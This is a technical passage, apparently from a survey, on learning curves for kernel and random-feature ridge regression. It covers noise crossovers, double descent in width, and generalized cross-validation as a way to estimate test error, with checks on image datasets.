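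For concentrated features, Cheng and Montanari proved that the ridgeless variance tends to (α − 1)σ². They also gave conditions under which the predicted variance vanishes. Let k be the number of eigenvalues at or above κ. It is enough that k/n goes to zero and that

(∑_(i>k) s_i)² / ∑_(i>k) s_i²

grows faster than n. The second quantity is an effective count of the small eigenvalues. Together, the conditions mean that the model spreads the noise thinly over far more than n components, none of which it learns well. Power laws fail the condition on k, since k/n tends to 1/c_α, or 0.64 for α = 2.

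The logarithmic spectrum in the table barely meets both conditions. Its ridgeless variance is about (α′ − 1)σ²/log n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size. With α′ = 2 and a million samples, the variance is still about 0.07σ². Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel in fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall this slowly.

Cheng and Montanari also analysed eigenvalues that fall in geometric steps, for which the predicted variance can keep oscillating as n grows and never approach a limit.

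### Exact constants with a small ridge

A ridge of the same order as s_n already changes the noise constant. Write t = λ/κ, which lies between 0 and 1. Since df1 = n(1 − t), the previous calculation gives

κ ≈ [c_α/(n(1 − t))]^α

variance ≈ σ²·(α − 1)(1 − t)/(1 + (α − 1)t).

Cheng and Montanari proved that these are the correct leading constants for concentrated features when λ is a fixed multiple of n^(−α). They allow the eigenvalues to deviate from an exact power law by slowly varying factors.

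For α = 2, t = 1/2 corresponds to λ ≈ 4.9/n². This ridge reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/3. If a = 2 as well, it raises the bias only from 2.5/n to 3.3/n. The variance constant is proved, but the bias constant in this example is not, because the target fails Cheng and Montanari's smoothness condition and nλ is too small for Misiakiewicz and Saeed's bound.

### How noise slows learning with a tuned ridge

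With noisy labels and α > 1, the variance vanishes only if λ shrinks more slowly than n^(−α). In that case κ is close to λ, and for a − 1 < 2α the two parts of the excess risk are, up to constants,

bias ~ κ^((a−1)/α), variance ~ σ²·κ^(−1/α)/n.

They balance when κ is of order (σ²/n)^(α/a), which makes the excess risk of order (σ²/n)^((a−1)/a). But a nonnegative ridge cannot bring κ below (c_α/n)^α. As long as the balancing value lies below this floor, noise hardly matters and the excess risk falls as n^(−(a−1)), just as it does without noise. The slower rate takes over when n exceeds roughly

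σ^(−2/(a−1)).

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) discovered this crossover in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* by analysing ridges of the form λ = n^(−ℓ). For ℓ ≥ α, the ridge is too small to matter, and the excess risk falls at the noiseless rate until it levels off at a multiple of σ². For ℓ < α, the variance falls as σ²·n^(−(1−ℓ/α)) and eventually dominates the excess risk if it falls more slowly than the bias.

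When a = α = 2, the whole curve has a closed form. The best ridge is nλ = σ², as in the matched case, and the equation for κ becomes quadratic in √κ. Its solution gives

excess risk ≈ (π/4)·[π/(2n) + √(π²/(4n²) + 4σ²/n)].

The excess risk is about 2.5/n when n is small and 1.6σ/√n when n is large. The two expressions are equal at n ≈ 2.5/σ², or about 25,000 samples for the noisy columns of the table, where σ² = 0.0001. The table shows the excess risk in units of 0.0001.

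| Samples n | No noise, no ridge | Noise, best ridge | Noise, no ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 247 | 248 | 248 |
| 1,000 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.247 | 0.635 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.170 | 1.02 |

Up to 1,000 samples, the measured learning curve for this problem would look the same as for a noiseless one, and tuning the ridge would have almost no benefit. At a million samples, the best ridge reduces the excess risk by a factor of six.

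Cui and colleagues report that the slow rate begins only once n also exceeds σ^(−2), which can be later than the crossover given here. This is because they restrict λ to a pure power of n. If λ may also contain a factor that depends on σ, there is only one crossover.

Their analysis also lets us check Cheng and Montanari's expectation that the best ridge is about the size of s_n. In the example, the ratio of the best λ to s_n is σ²n, which is 0.01 at 100 samples and 100 at a million, so the expectation holds only around the crossover.

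### Source and capacity conditions

Statisticians usually describe the same problem without assuming exact power laws. The capacity condition with exponent α requires ∑_i s_i^(1/α) to be finite, which limits how slowly the eigenvalues fall. The source condition with exponent r requires

∑_i v_i²/s_i^(2r)

to be finite, so a larger r means a smoother target relative to the kernel. At r = 1/2 this is the squared length of the weights, and at r = 1 it is the sum in Cheng and Montanari's smoothness condition. Exact power laws lie at the edge of both conditions, with r = (a − 1)/(2α). In these terms, the noiseless exponent is 2α·min(r, 1), and the exponent with noise and the best ridge is

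2α·min(r, 1)/(1 + 2α·min(r, 1)).

For r below 1, the noisy exponent matches the classical minimax rate, which is the best possible worst-case rate under these conditions. Caponnetto and De Vito obtained this rate in 2007. The faster rates that Bordelon and colleagues, among others, reported around 2020 therefore looked puzzling. One suggested explanation was that the faster rates described typical problems, whereas the classical theory describes the worst case.

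Cui and colleagues showed that label noise explains the difference between the minimax rate and the faster rates. The minimax rate assumes noisy labels and a tuned ridge penalty, while the faster rates assume noiseless labels. With noisy labels, typical problems with Gaussian features have the same exponent as the worst case. For α = a = 2, the exponent is 1 without noise and 1/2 with it.

Their derivation is not fully rigorous, because it takes the number of features p to infinity before the sample size n grows, whereas the theorem they start from keeps p/n fixed. Their simulations matched the predicted curves closely in every regime.

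### Bounds that hold up to constants

Other work bounds the error from above and below without finding its exact limit. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler did this for ridgeless regression in 2020, and Tsigler and Bartlett extended it to ridge regression. Their bounds depend on the eigenvalues through effective ranks like the one above and allow infinitely many features. The bounds leave some multiplicative constants unspecified but are precise enough to distinguish benign overfitting from the other kinds. The 2020 paper showed that overfitting is benign for the logarithmic spectrum but not for power laws with α > 1.

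A bound with an unspecified constant does not show the factor α − 1 in the excess risk. The ridgeless fit has an excess risk of 0.1σ² when α = 1.1 and 2σ² when α = 3, but both are "of order σ²". Such bounds also cannot be used to determine which of two ridges is better if their errors differ by a factor smaller than the constant.

Even explicit bounds can be loose. From the formula, Cheng and Montanari derived a simpler upper bound on the predicted variance,

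σ²·(k + ∑_(i>k) (s_i/s_(k+1))²)/(n − df2),

with k defined as before. For α = 2, n = 100 and no ridge, it gives 1.7σ², where the formula gives 0.99σ². Rewriting the bound in terms of the effective rank, as they also do, raises it to 5.7σ².

Cruder bounds can cover features for which nobody has proved the formula. In *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues bounded the error for broad classes of kernels, including those with dependent and heavy-tailed features. When λ is at least of order s_n, their upper bounds have the same exponents as for independent features, so the error falls at least as fast as the rates of Cui and colleagues. They also proved that, without a ridge or noise, the error falls exactly as n^(−(a−1)) when a − 1 lies between α and 2α. Their guarantee is weaker for rougher targets.

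With noise and no ridge, the guarantee no longer holds. The variance is of order σ² for independent features, but for general kernels its upper bound grows as σ²·n^(2(α−1)), up to logarithms. Some kernels do show this growth. In simulations on a disk with up to 1,000 samples, the variance of a neural tangent kernel with one hidden layer kept growing, while that of the Laplace kernel stayed nearly constant. Cheng and colleagues conclude that predictions based on Gaussian features are reliable for kernels only when the ridge is large enough, and that without a ridge, eigenvalue decay does not determine the error.

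## Ridge regression on random features

A kernel can have infinitely many features, so the learning curves above depend on the sample size n alone. A neural network has a finite width, which also limits its accuracy. Ridge regression on random features is the simplest model in which both sample size and width limit accuracy. It draws N features at random, keeps them fixed, and fits only the output weights. The test error depends on two sources of randomness, the data and the features, and each raises the effective ridge.

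### The model

Let g(w, x) be a function of a weight vector w and an input x. Draw w_1, …, w_N independently from a fixed distribution and predict with

f̂(x) = (1/√N)·∑_a b_a g(w_a, x),

where the output weights b_a minimise the usual ridge objective with penalty λ‖b‖². If g(w, x) = h(w·x) for some activation function h, this is a two-layer neural network with an untrained first layer.

The fit is the same as that of kernel ridge regression with the random kernel (1/N)·∑_a g(w_a, x)g(w_a, x′). As N grows, this kernel approaches its average k(x, x′). Rahimi and Recht introduced random features in 2007 to approximate k with less computation. From here on, s_i and v_i are the eigenvalues and target coefficients for k.

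The feature function has an expansion

g(w, x) = ∑_i √s_i·ζ_i(w)·φ_i(x),

in which the ζ_i are orthonormal under the distribution of the weights, just as the φ_i are under that of the inputs. If Gaussian universality holds for both, we can treat all the ζ_i and φ_i as independent standard Gaussians. The model is then linear: it multiplies a Gaussian input with covariance Σ by a random p×N Gaussian matrix F, divides by √N, and runs ridge regression on the N results.

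### Two coupled equations

Atanasov and colleagues solve the linear model in two steps. With F held fixed, it is ordinary ridge regression, and the relevant covariance is

Σ_F = Σ^(1/2)FFᵀΣ^(1/2)/N.

The usual equation for the effective ridge gives a value κ1 that depends on the eigenvalues of Σ_F. But Σ_F has the form of a sample covariance, with the N columns of F in place of the n samples. The deterministic equivalent therefore applies a second time, replacing Σ_F with Σ and κ1 with a larger value κ2. The degrees of freedom do not change, so

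κ1 = λ + κ1·df1/n

κ2 = κ1 + κ2·df1/N,

where df1 is the sum of s_i/(s_i + κ2). Each step multiplies the ridge by the S-transform of one source of noise. Together the equations say that

λ = κ2·(1 − df1/n)(1 − df1/N),

which bisection solves easily, because the right side increases with κ2 wherever df1 is below both n and N.

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, derived the test error for any spectrum and target, though not rigorously. With L_i = s_i/(s_i + κ2), df2 = ∑_i L_i² and

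ρ = (df1 − df2)/(N − df2),

their formula simplifies to

test error ≈ [∑_i ((1 − L_i)² + ρL_i(1 − L_i))·v_i² + σ²] / (1 − [df2 + ρ(df1 − df2)]/n).

As N goes to infinity, ρ goes to zero, κ1 and κ2 both go to κ, and we recover the kernel formula. If n goes to infinity instead, with N and nλ fixed, ρ goes to 1 and the excess risk becomes ∑_i (1 − L_i)v_i². This is the part of the target that no combination of the N random functions can fit.

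Without a ridge and with N > n, df1 equals n, so κ2 is the same as the kernel's effective ridge. The cost of finite width is then a separate term:

excess risk ≈ (kernel's excess risk) + [∑_i (1 − L_i)v_i² + σ²]·n/(N − n).

It diverges at N = n, which produces a double-descent peak as the width varies.

With the best ridge, the predicted error has no peak, for the same reason as in the kernel formula. At a fixed κ2, a larger N lowers ρ and a larger n raises the denominator, and both changes lower the predicted error. Simon and colleagues proved that, with the best ridge, more features and more data always lower the predicted error for every spectrum and target, so the infinitely wide model is best.

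### Replacing the activation with a linear part and noise

For a nonlinear activation in high dimension, a simpler Gaussian model has the same error. Suppose the input has d coordinates and w·x is approximately a standard normal variable G. Define

μ0 = E[h(G)], μ1 = E[G·h(G)], μ*² = E[h(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

Gaussian equivalence then replaces each feature by

h(w_a·x) → μ0 + μ1·(w_a·x) + μ*·ξ_a,

where ξ_a is standard Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every feature and every input. For the ReLU activation, h(t) = max(t, 0), the constants are μ0 ≈ 0.40, μ1 = 0.5 and μ*² ≈ 0.091.

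The real remainder is a fixed function of x, not noise, but it is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. The remainders of different features are also nearly uncorrelated with each other, because two random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimension. When n and N are proportional to d, there is too little data to exploit the structure left in the remainders.

The coupled equations need only a small change. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the noise is equivalent to a very large number of tiny eigenvalues that sum to μ*². These eigenvalues add μ*²/κ2 to df1 and nothing to df2. They belong to the kernel's quadratic and higher components, which already acted as extra ridge when N was infinite.

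### The error peak at N = n

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved the exact limit of the error when inputs and weights are distributed uniformly on a sphere, n, N and d grow in proportion, and λ > 0 is fixed. The target is a linear function plus, optionally, a random nonlinear one, which again acts as label noise.

The next table gives the results of applying the coupled equations to one of their examples, which has ReLU features, n = 3d, no label noise and a linear target of variance 1.

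| N/n | Excess risk, λ → 0 | Excess risk, best λ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | unbounded | 0.26 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Infinite | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The peak appears even though the labels have no noise. In linear regression on the raw inputs, only the variance diverges at the peak, but with random features the bias diverges too. The lowest error is at infinite width, and for the two widest models in the table the best nonnegative ridge is zero. Mei and Montanari found that when the signal-to-noise ratio is below a critical value, the best ridge is positive even for a very wide model.

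Their theorem takes the limit of large dimension before λ goes to zero. They conjecture that the ridgeless fit itself has the same limit.

### A bound without a fixed ratio of n, N and d

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved the general formula at finite n and N, as Simon and colleagues had conjectured. The target is fixed, and the kernel k may have infinitely many eigenvalues. In typical cases the relative error in the excess risk is of order

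n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2),

up to logarithms, provided that the ridge is not too small.

The main restriction is again that quadratic forms must concentrate, here for the weights as well as the inputs, which excludes many nonlinear features. The paper predicts that splitting the features into a low and a high part, as Misiakiewicz and Saeed did for kernels, would extend the theorem to the sphere, but leaves this to future work. The firmest results for nonlinear activations therefore still concern particular limits. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these include n and N proportional to d, and ridge regression on the sphere with n and N growing as powers of d. When n and N are of order d², Gaussian equivalence can fail for losses other than the squared error.

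Dabo and Bigot (2026), in *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data*, let each sample have its own diagonal covariance and derived the limiting training and test errors for random linear targets. They simulated Gaussian inputs with the variances of the ten digit classes in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With n = 300 and a cubic activation, the predictions closely matched the simulated error, which again peaked near N = n.

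Two other papers study a student model that learns from the predictions of a teacher model instead of the true labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses random feature models for both the teacher and the student, and separates the student's error into a part due to the teacher's label noise and a part due to the teacher's bias. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that one effective ridge is enough to describe the teacher's error. The student's error requires two resolvents because it depends on the teacher's random features twice. The derivation assumes Gaussian features and drops lower-order terms.

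### Variance from data, features and noise

Atanasov and colleagues split the excess risk according to which source of randomness causes it. They define bias as Canatar and colleagues do, but average over the random features too. It is ∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i², and everything else is variance:

- The training inputs alone contribute the bias times df2/(n − df2).
- The features alone contribute ρ·∑_i L_i(1 − L_i)v_i².
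- A joint part disappears if we average the fit over either the inputs or the features.
- Label noise has no effect of its own, because averaging over training inputs removes it. It contributes σ²·df2/(n − df2) together with the inputs, and a further amount that also requires random features.

The peak at N = n comes entirely from the joint parts. Mei and Montanari see it in the bias because they average only over label noise, so their bias includes the joint effect of inputs and features.

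In the ReLU example with N = 2n and no ridge, the excess risk is 0.173. The bias is 0.021, and the training inputs alone add 0.007. The remaining 0.145, or 84% of the total, involves the features, even though the model has twice as many features as samples.

Averaging the predictions of many models trained on the same data, each with its own random features, removes this part of the error. The average approaches kernel ridge regression with the ridge raised from λ to λ/(1 − df1/N). With no ridge and N > n, this limit is the ridgeless kernel fit.

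Feature variance can dominate even at much larger N, because the error from finite width depends on 1 − L_i, while the kernel's error depends on (1 − L_i)². For a component that the model has nearly learned, with L_i = 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.0001. So the smoother the target, the larger the share of the error that comes from the random features.

### Scaling in n and N

Take s_i = i^(−α) and v_i² = i^(−a) again, with no noise and no ridge. Then κ2 falls as the smaller of n and N to the power −α. Up to constants, the excess risk is

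n^(−min(a−1, 2α)) + n^(−min(a−1, α))·n/(N − n) if n < N,

N^(−min(a−1, α))/(1 − N/n) if N < n.

The smaller of n and N is the bottleneck, and the test error falls as a power of it, with an exponent that depends on the spectrum and the target. The larger one only adds a correction proportional to its inverse. Empirical scaling laws for language models also have separate power laws for model size and data, each of which applies when that quantity is the bottleneck.

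If a − 1 ≤ α, data and features are interchangeable as far as the exponents go. For smoother targets, they are not. The error then falls more slowly with N than with n, and there is a range of sample sizes below N in which feature variance sets the rate. Atanasov and colleagues found that this range begins when n is of order

N^(1/(1 + min(a−1, 2α) − α)).

With α = 2 and a = 4, the exponent is 1/2. The kernel's excess risk is about 6.1/n³, and finite width adds about 4.1/(n(N − n)). A model with 10,000 features therefore stops following the kernel's n⁻³ rate at about 120 samples. At 1,000 samples, its excess risk is about 75 times the kernel's, even though it has ten times as many features as samples. To keep that rate, N would have to grow as n².

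With noisy labels and the best ridge, however, the variance due to noise limits the rate, and extra features soon stop improving it. Defilippis and colleagues found the smallest number of features, N, that still achieves the kernel's rate. It is of order n^(1/a) if a − 1 ≤ α, and n^(1−α/a) if a − 1 lies between α and 2α. For α = 2 and a = 4, N is of order √n, whereas an earlier bound by Rudi and Rosasco required n^0.625. For a million samples, that is about 1,000 features instead of 5,600, ignoring constants.

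These rates assume that the hidden weights have no preferred directions. If the eigenvalues of the weight covariance follow a power law with an exponent above 1, the variance due to features does not vanish even at infinite width, because only a few directions carry most of the signal through the layer. For exponents between 1/2 and 1, this variance vanishes, but more slowly than 1/N.

### Fixed features and learned features

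A real network also trains its hidden layers, so its features come to depend on the data. The random features here are independent of both the data and the target, and the derivation relies on the matrix F being independent of Σ and of the training sample. Atanasov and colleagues expect their method to break down once training correlates the layers with each other and with the data. They also suggest that trained layers can coordinate to route a low-dimensional signal along their high-variance directions, which random layers cannot do.

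The formula covers some features shaped by training, as long as their distribution is known. Defilippis and colleagues tested it on a network whose hidden weights all have a random component along one direction that overlaps with the target's. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer network has this structure after its first training step. With n = 500, the predictions agreed closely with simulations at every width they tried. But the calculation took the eigenvalues and target coefficients as inputs, and the theory of random features cannot predict them for a fully trained network.

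## Estimating test error from the training data alone

In practice we don't know the eigenvalues of Σ or the target coefficients, but the training error depends on them in almost the same way as the test error does. The two errors differ by a factor that we can compute from the kernel matrix. Dividing the training error by this factor gives an estimate of the test error called generalized cross-validation (GCV).

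### The ratio of training error to test error

The residuals on the training set are λ(K/n + λI)^(-1)y, so the mean squared training error is

(λ²/n)·yᵀ(K/n + λI)^(-2)y.

Averaging over the label noise splits it into a target part, λ²βᵀQΣ̂Qβ, and a noise part, (σ²λ²/n)·Tr[(K/n + λI)^(-2)].

In the target part, QΣ̂Q is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ, so differentiating the deterministic equivalent of λQ gives

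target part ≈ (λ/κ)²·(dκ/dλ)·∑_i (1 − L_i)²v_i².

For the noise part, let ŝ_1, …, ŝ_n be the eigenvalues of K/n. Apart from zeros, they are also the eigenvalues of Σ̂, so the sum of ŝ_i/(λ + ŝ_i) equals Tr(I − λQ), which is close to df1. Therefore

(1/n)·∑_i λ/(λ + ŝ_i) ≈ 1 − df1/n = λ/κ,

where the last step is the equation for κ. Dividing by λ and differentiating shows that the average of 1/(λ + ŝ_i)² is close to (dκ/dλ)/κ², so the noise part is about (λ/κ)²·(dκ/dλ)·σ². Since dκ/dλ = 1/(1 − df2/n), the two parts add up to

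training error ≈ (λ/κ)²·test error.

The cavity method gave the same relation for each sample separately. The ratio λ/κ does not depend on the target or the noise level, and the average of λ/(λ + ŝ_i) estimates it from the training inputs alone.

### GCV

Solving for the test error gives the GCV estimate:

GCV = training error / [(1/n)·∑_i λ/(λ + ŝ_i)]² = n·yᵀ(K + nλI)^(-2)y / (Tr[(K + nλI)^(-1)])².

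Craven and Wahba proposed it in 1978 for fitting smooth curves to noisy data, long before anyone had the formula for the test error. They started from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each label from a fit to all the other samples. As Misiakiewicz and Saeed recount, this does not require n separate fits. With S = K(K + nλI)^(-1), the leave-one-out error on sample j is

(y_j − f̂(x_j))/(1 − S_jj).

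GCV replaces each S_jj with the average of all n. This usually does little harm, by an argument from random matrix theory. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, 1 − S_jj equals 1/(1 + x_jᵀQ_(j)x_j/n), which is close to λ/κ for every sample if the quadratic forms concentrate.

Leave-one-out cross-validation and GCV give different estimates if the samples' leverages do not concentrate around a common value. For Louart's samples of two lengths, with p = n/2 and no ridge penalty, the true test error and the leave-one-out estimate are both 2.67σ², but GCV gives 2σ².

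At zero ridge with p > n, the training error and the factor λ/κ are both zero, but λ cancels in the second form of GCV. As long as K is invertible, the limit is

n·yᵀK^(-2)y / (Tr K^(-1))².

We can check this for identity covariance with p = 2n, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. By the Marčenko–Pastur law, the average of 1/ŝ_i is 1 and the average of 1/ŝ_i² is 2. The target contributes 0.5 to yᵀ(K/n)^(-2)y/n and the noise contributes 2σ² = 0.5, so GCV equals 1, which matches the test error found earlier for this case. The table gives the predicted values at other ridges.

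| λ | λ/κ | Training error | Training error/(λ/κ)² = test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.070 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.11 |

The training error always rises with λ, while the corrected value is lowest at the best ridge, λ = 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues simulated the identity-covariance case at λ = 0.001 and found that GCV agreed closely with the true error across sample sizes.

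With very few samples, the estimate can be poor. For Johnstone's ten eigenvalues with λ = 0.1, the average of λ/(λ + ŝ_i) implies κ ≈ 0.30 instead of 0.37. If β has equal components along the ten sample eigenvectors, the GCV estimate averaged over the label noise is 0.58, while the true test error is 0.78.

### The kernel alignment risk estimator

Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, derived the same expression in a different way. Craven and Wahba had modified a procedure for holding out samples, without using the population covariance. Jacot and colleagues assumed Gaussian features, approximated the expected test error and the expected training error separately, and found that their ratio was (κ/λ)². They then showed that the kernel matrix determines κ closely enough to estimate the ratio from data.

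Their error bounds are small only if λ√n is large compared with the sum of the eigenvalues. Since κ is at most λ + (1/n)·∑_i s_i, κ/λ is then close to 1 and the training error hardly needs correcting. Their experiments went well beyond this range. With a Gaussian kernel, they separated the handwritten digits 7 and 9 using 2,000 images from MNIST, and two classes of particle-physics events using 1,000 samples from the Higgs dataset. The estimate followed the test error closely as they varied the ridge and the kernel width.

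Jacot and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the ridge and the kernel width together, on 200 MNIST images. Their estimator and leave-one-out cross-validation both selected the settings with the lowest test error. The likelihood of the labels under a Gaussian process, another popular criterion, was highest at ridges that were too large. Multiplying the kernel and the ridge by the same constant changes the likelihood but not the predictions or GCV.

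### Kernels from image-recognition networks

Two years later, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) ran a larger test in *More Than a Toy*, using kernels from ResNets, a standard family of image-recognition networks, with 18 to 101 layers. Each image's features were the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter, so there were far more features than samples. Some networks had random parameters, and others had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The regression tasks came from five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

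These kernels performed well enough to make the test realistic. On CIFAR-100, kernel regression with a pretrained ResNet-34 misclassified 19.0% of test images. Training the whole network further on the same data gave an error of 15.9%, and linear regression on its last layer gave 33.9%.

Wei and colleagues compared three predictors of the squared test error over many sample sizes and ridges:

- GCV.
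- The length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n, which appears in many classical bounds.
- A formula based on Dobriban and Wager's theorem, which uses the sample eigenvalues and assumes that the target has no preferred direction. Its signal strength and noise level were fitted to the measured test errors, an advantage that no practical estimator would have.

More than 90% of the GCV predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were nearly perfect for large nλ and slightly off for small nλ, and at fixed nλ they tended to improve as n grew. GCV was accurate even where the training error was far below the test error. Its correlation with the test error was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting, while the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.98 for the eigenvalue-based formula and from −0.79 to −0.48 for the weight length.

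The next table gives the exponent of the power law by which the error falls with n when the ridge is tuned. A negative exponent means the predictor rises with n.

| Dataset and network | Measured | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Weight length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.008 | −0.121 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.134 | −0.044 |
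| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.070 | −0.166 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.035 | −0.188 |

The length of the weight vector fails to predict test error because fitting more images takes ever longer weight vectors. Without a ridge, the length grew faster than √n while the test error fell. The CIFAR-10 labels are almost free of noise, so the ridgeless weights are essentially the projection of β onto the span of the training samples and cannot be longer than β. Wei and colleagues conclude that β is best thought of as infinitely long, which makes any bound in terms of ‖β‖ useless. The formula based on eigenvalues fails because it does not account for which components contain the target.

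### When GCV provably works

Wei and colleagues also proved a theorem that avoids ‖β‖. It assumes a local random matrix law, here meaning that the deterministic equivalent holds to within about n^(-1/2) both on average over the eigenvalues and in each fixed direction. If the target has variance at most 1 and the labels have no noise, the error of GCV is then at most of order

n^(-1/2)·[s_1/λ + (∑_i s_i/(nλ))^(3/2)],

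up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Label noise adds no real difficulty, because one can treat it as an extra feature with a vanishingly small eigenvalue.

The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. Such laws have been proved for linear mixtures of independent variables, but ResNet features are not such mixtures, so Wei and colleagues could only check that measurable quantities were related as the law predicts. The bound is also useless when λ is of order 1/n, a natural size for the ridge, and they listed this case as an open problem.

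Misiakiewicz and Saeed have since solved this problem for some kernels. Under the conditions of their general kernel theorem at zero ridge, the ratio of GCV to the test error is close to 1 simultaneously for all λ from zero up to any fixed power of n. Inner-product kernels on the sphere meet these conditions, with the same error rate as for the formula itself. If the sum of the small eigenvalues is too small, the guarantee still holds for λ above some positive minimum.

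Because the guarantee covers all ridges at once, it also covers a ridge chosen using the data. Suppose GCV is within 1% of the test error at every λ. The ridge that minimises GCV then has a test error at most 1.01/0.99 times the lowest possible, or about 2% above it. If the minimum is shallow, the chosen λ may be far from the best one, but their test errors will still be close. However, if σ² = 1 and the lowest excess risk is 0.01, a 2% increase in test error would triple the excess risk.

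For linear features, Stark and Dörnemann proved in October 2026 that GCV is within order n^(-1/2) of the test error, uniformly over any fixed range of positive ridge penalties λ. The excess error from choosing λ by GCV is of the same order. Their result concerns the error of the particular fit, including the effect of the noise in its training labels. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) addresses the case where the linear model is misspecified.

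### Sample sizes not yet collected

Generalized cross-validation (GCV) estimates the test error of a model fit to the available samples. Applying it to subsets of those n samples estimates the learning curve up to n, but not beyond. GCV also cannot separate label noise from the part of the target that the model has not learned. A test error of 0.2 could come almost entirely from noise, which more data would not remove, or almost entirely from the unlearned part of the target.

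The formula does allow a limited forecast, because its numerator and df2 depend on the sample size only through κ. Jacot and colleagues give an estimate of the numerator from the training data,

yᵀ(K/n + λI)^(-2)y / Tr[(K/n + λI)^(-2)],

and dividing it by GCV estimates 1 − df2/n. In the example with p = 2n and no ridge, the numerator is 0.5 and df2 is n/2. Twice as many samples would therefore give a test error of 0.5/(1 − 1/4), or about 0.67, at the ridge that keeps κ at 1, which is λ = 0.5. The best ridge for the doubled sample gives 0.64, but it requires κ = 0.64, and the original sample cannot reach any κ below 1. The forecast is thus an upper limit on the error with a tuned ridge, and it becomes looser the further ahead one looks.

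Predicting the test error for training sets larger than the one available requires extrapolation. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α), then Tr(K^(-1)) grows as n^α. If the v_i² fall as i^(−a) with a < α + 1 and the labels have no noise, then yᵀ(K + nλI)^(-1)y grows as κ^(−(1+α−a)/α). Wei and colleagues measured both growth rates on the training data and used them to estimate the exponent of the learning curve, a − 1. For a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the estimated exponent was 0.128 and the measured one was 0.124. For the same network with random parameters, the estimate was 0.016 and the measured exponent was 0.014.

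The two estimates also show that pretraining slowed the decay of the eigenvalues, lowering α from 1.48 to 1.26, which by itself would make learning harder. But pretraining also moved much more of the target into the components with large eigenvalues, so the error fell far faster with n.

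## How well the formula predicts error on real data

To test the omniscient risk estimate on real data, researchers estimate the eigenvalues s_i and the target coefficients v_i from a large sample and use the formula to predict the error at smaller n. They then train on random subsets of size n and compare the measured error with the prediction.

### Treating the dataset as the population

Canatar and colleagues take a dataset of M images, training and test images together, and treat it as the whole population, with every image equally likely. The eigenvalue equation for the kernel then involves only the M×M kernel matrix K. If u_i are the unit eigenvectors of K and y is the list of all M labels, then

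s_i = i-th eigenvalue of K/M, v_i = u_i·y/√M.

With several classes, there is one target per class, equal to 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest, and the total predicted error is the sum of the predicted errors for these targets. The noise level σ² is zero unless the experimenters add noise, because on a fixed list of images the labels define the target's values, even when a label is wrong.

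This test's weakness is that the population includes the training images. A fit without a ridge penalty has zero error on those n images, so its average error over the whole dataset is only 1 − n/M times its average error on the other M − n images.

The estimated eigenvalues have the same bias. Let κ̂ be the effective ridge that they give for n samples and no explicit ridge. By the deterministic equivalent for M samples, a ridge κ̂ on the sample covariance gives the same degrees of freedom as a ridge κ̂/(1 − df1/M) on the population covariance. Since df1 = n here,

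κ̂ = (1 − n/M)·κ.

The estimated numerator is the training error of a fit to all M images with ridge κ̂. By the relation between training and test error, it equals the true numerator times (1 − n/M)²/(1 − df2/M). The estimated denominator equals the true one times (1 − n/M)/(1 − df2/M). Dividing one by the other gives

predicted error ≈ (1 − n/M)·(error on new images).

So the prediction should match the average over the dataset and be too low for new images. The earlier example had 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 of 0.01. If M = 100, the kernel matrix has about 90 small eigenvalues near 0.1 instead of the 1,000. For n = 50, a target in the large components and no noise, the true excess risk is about 0.042, but the estimated spectrum gives about 0.021.

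The formula has no free parameters, so agreement in such a test supports the Gaussian universality assumption for real features. But the test uses random subsets of a known dataset, and the estimates require labels for all M images.

A larger or separate sample reduces the bias. Kamisoyama and colleagues estimate the eigenvalues of their quantum kernels, which have finitely many features, from a large sample. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) suggests correcting the sample eigenvalues by shrinkage.

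### Image experiments from 2020 to 2024

Bordelon and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2020 on 8,000 random MNIST images. They used the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network and also trained a network of that kind. Both learning curves, with error averaged over all 8,000 images, matched the predicted curve.

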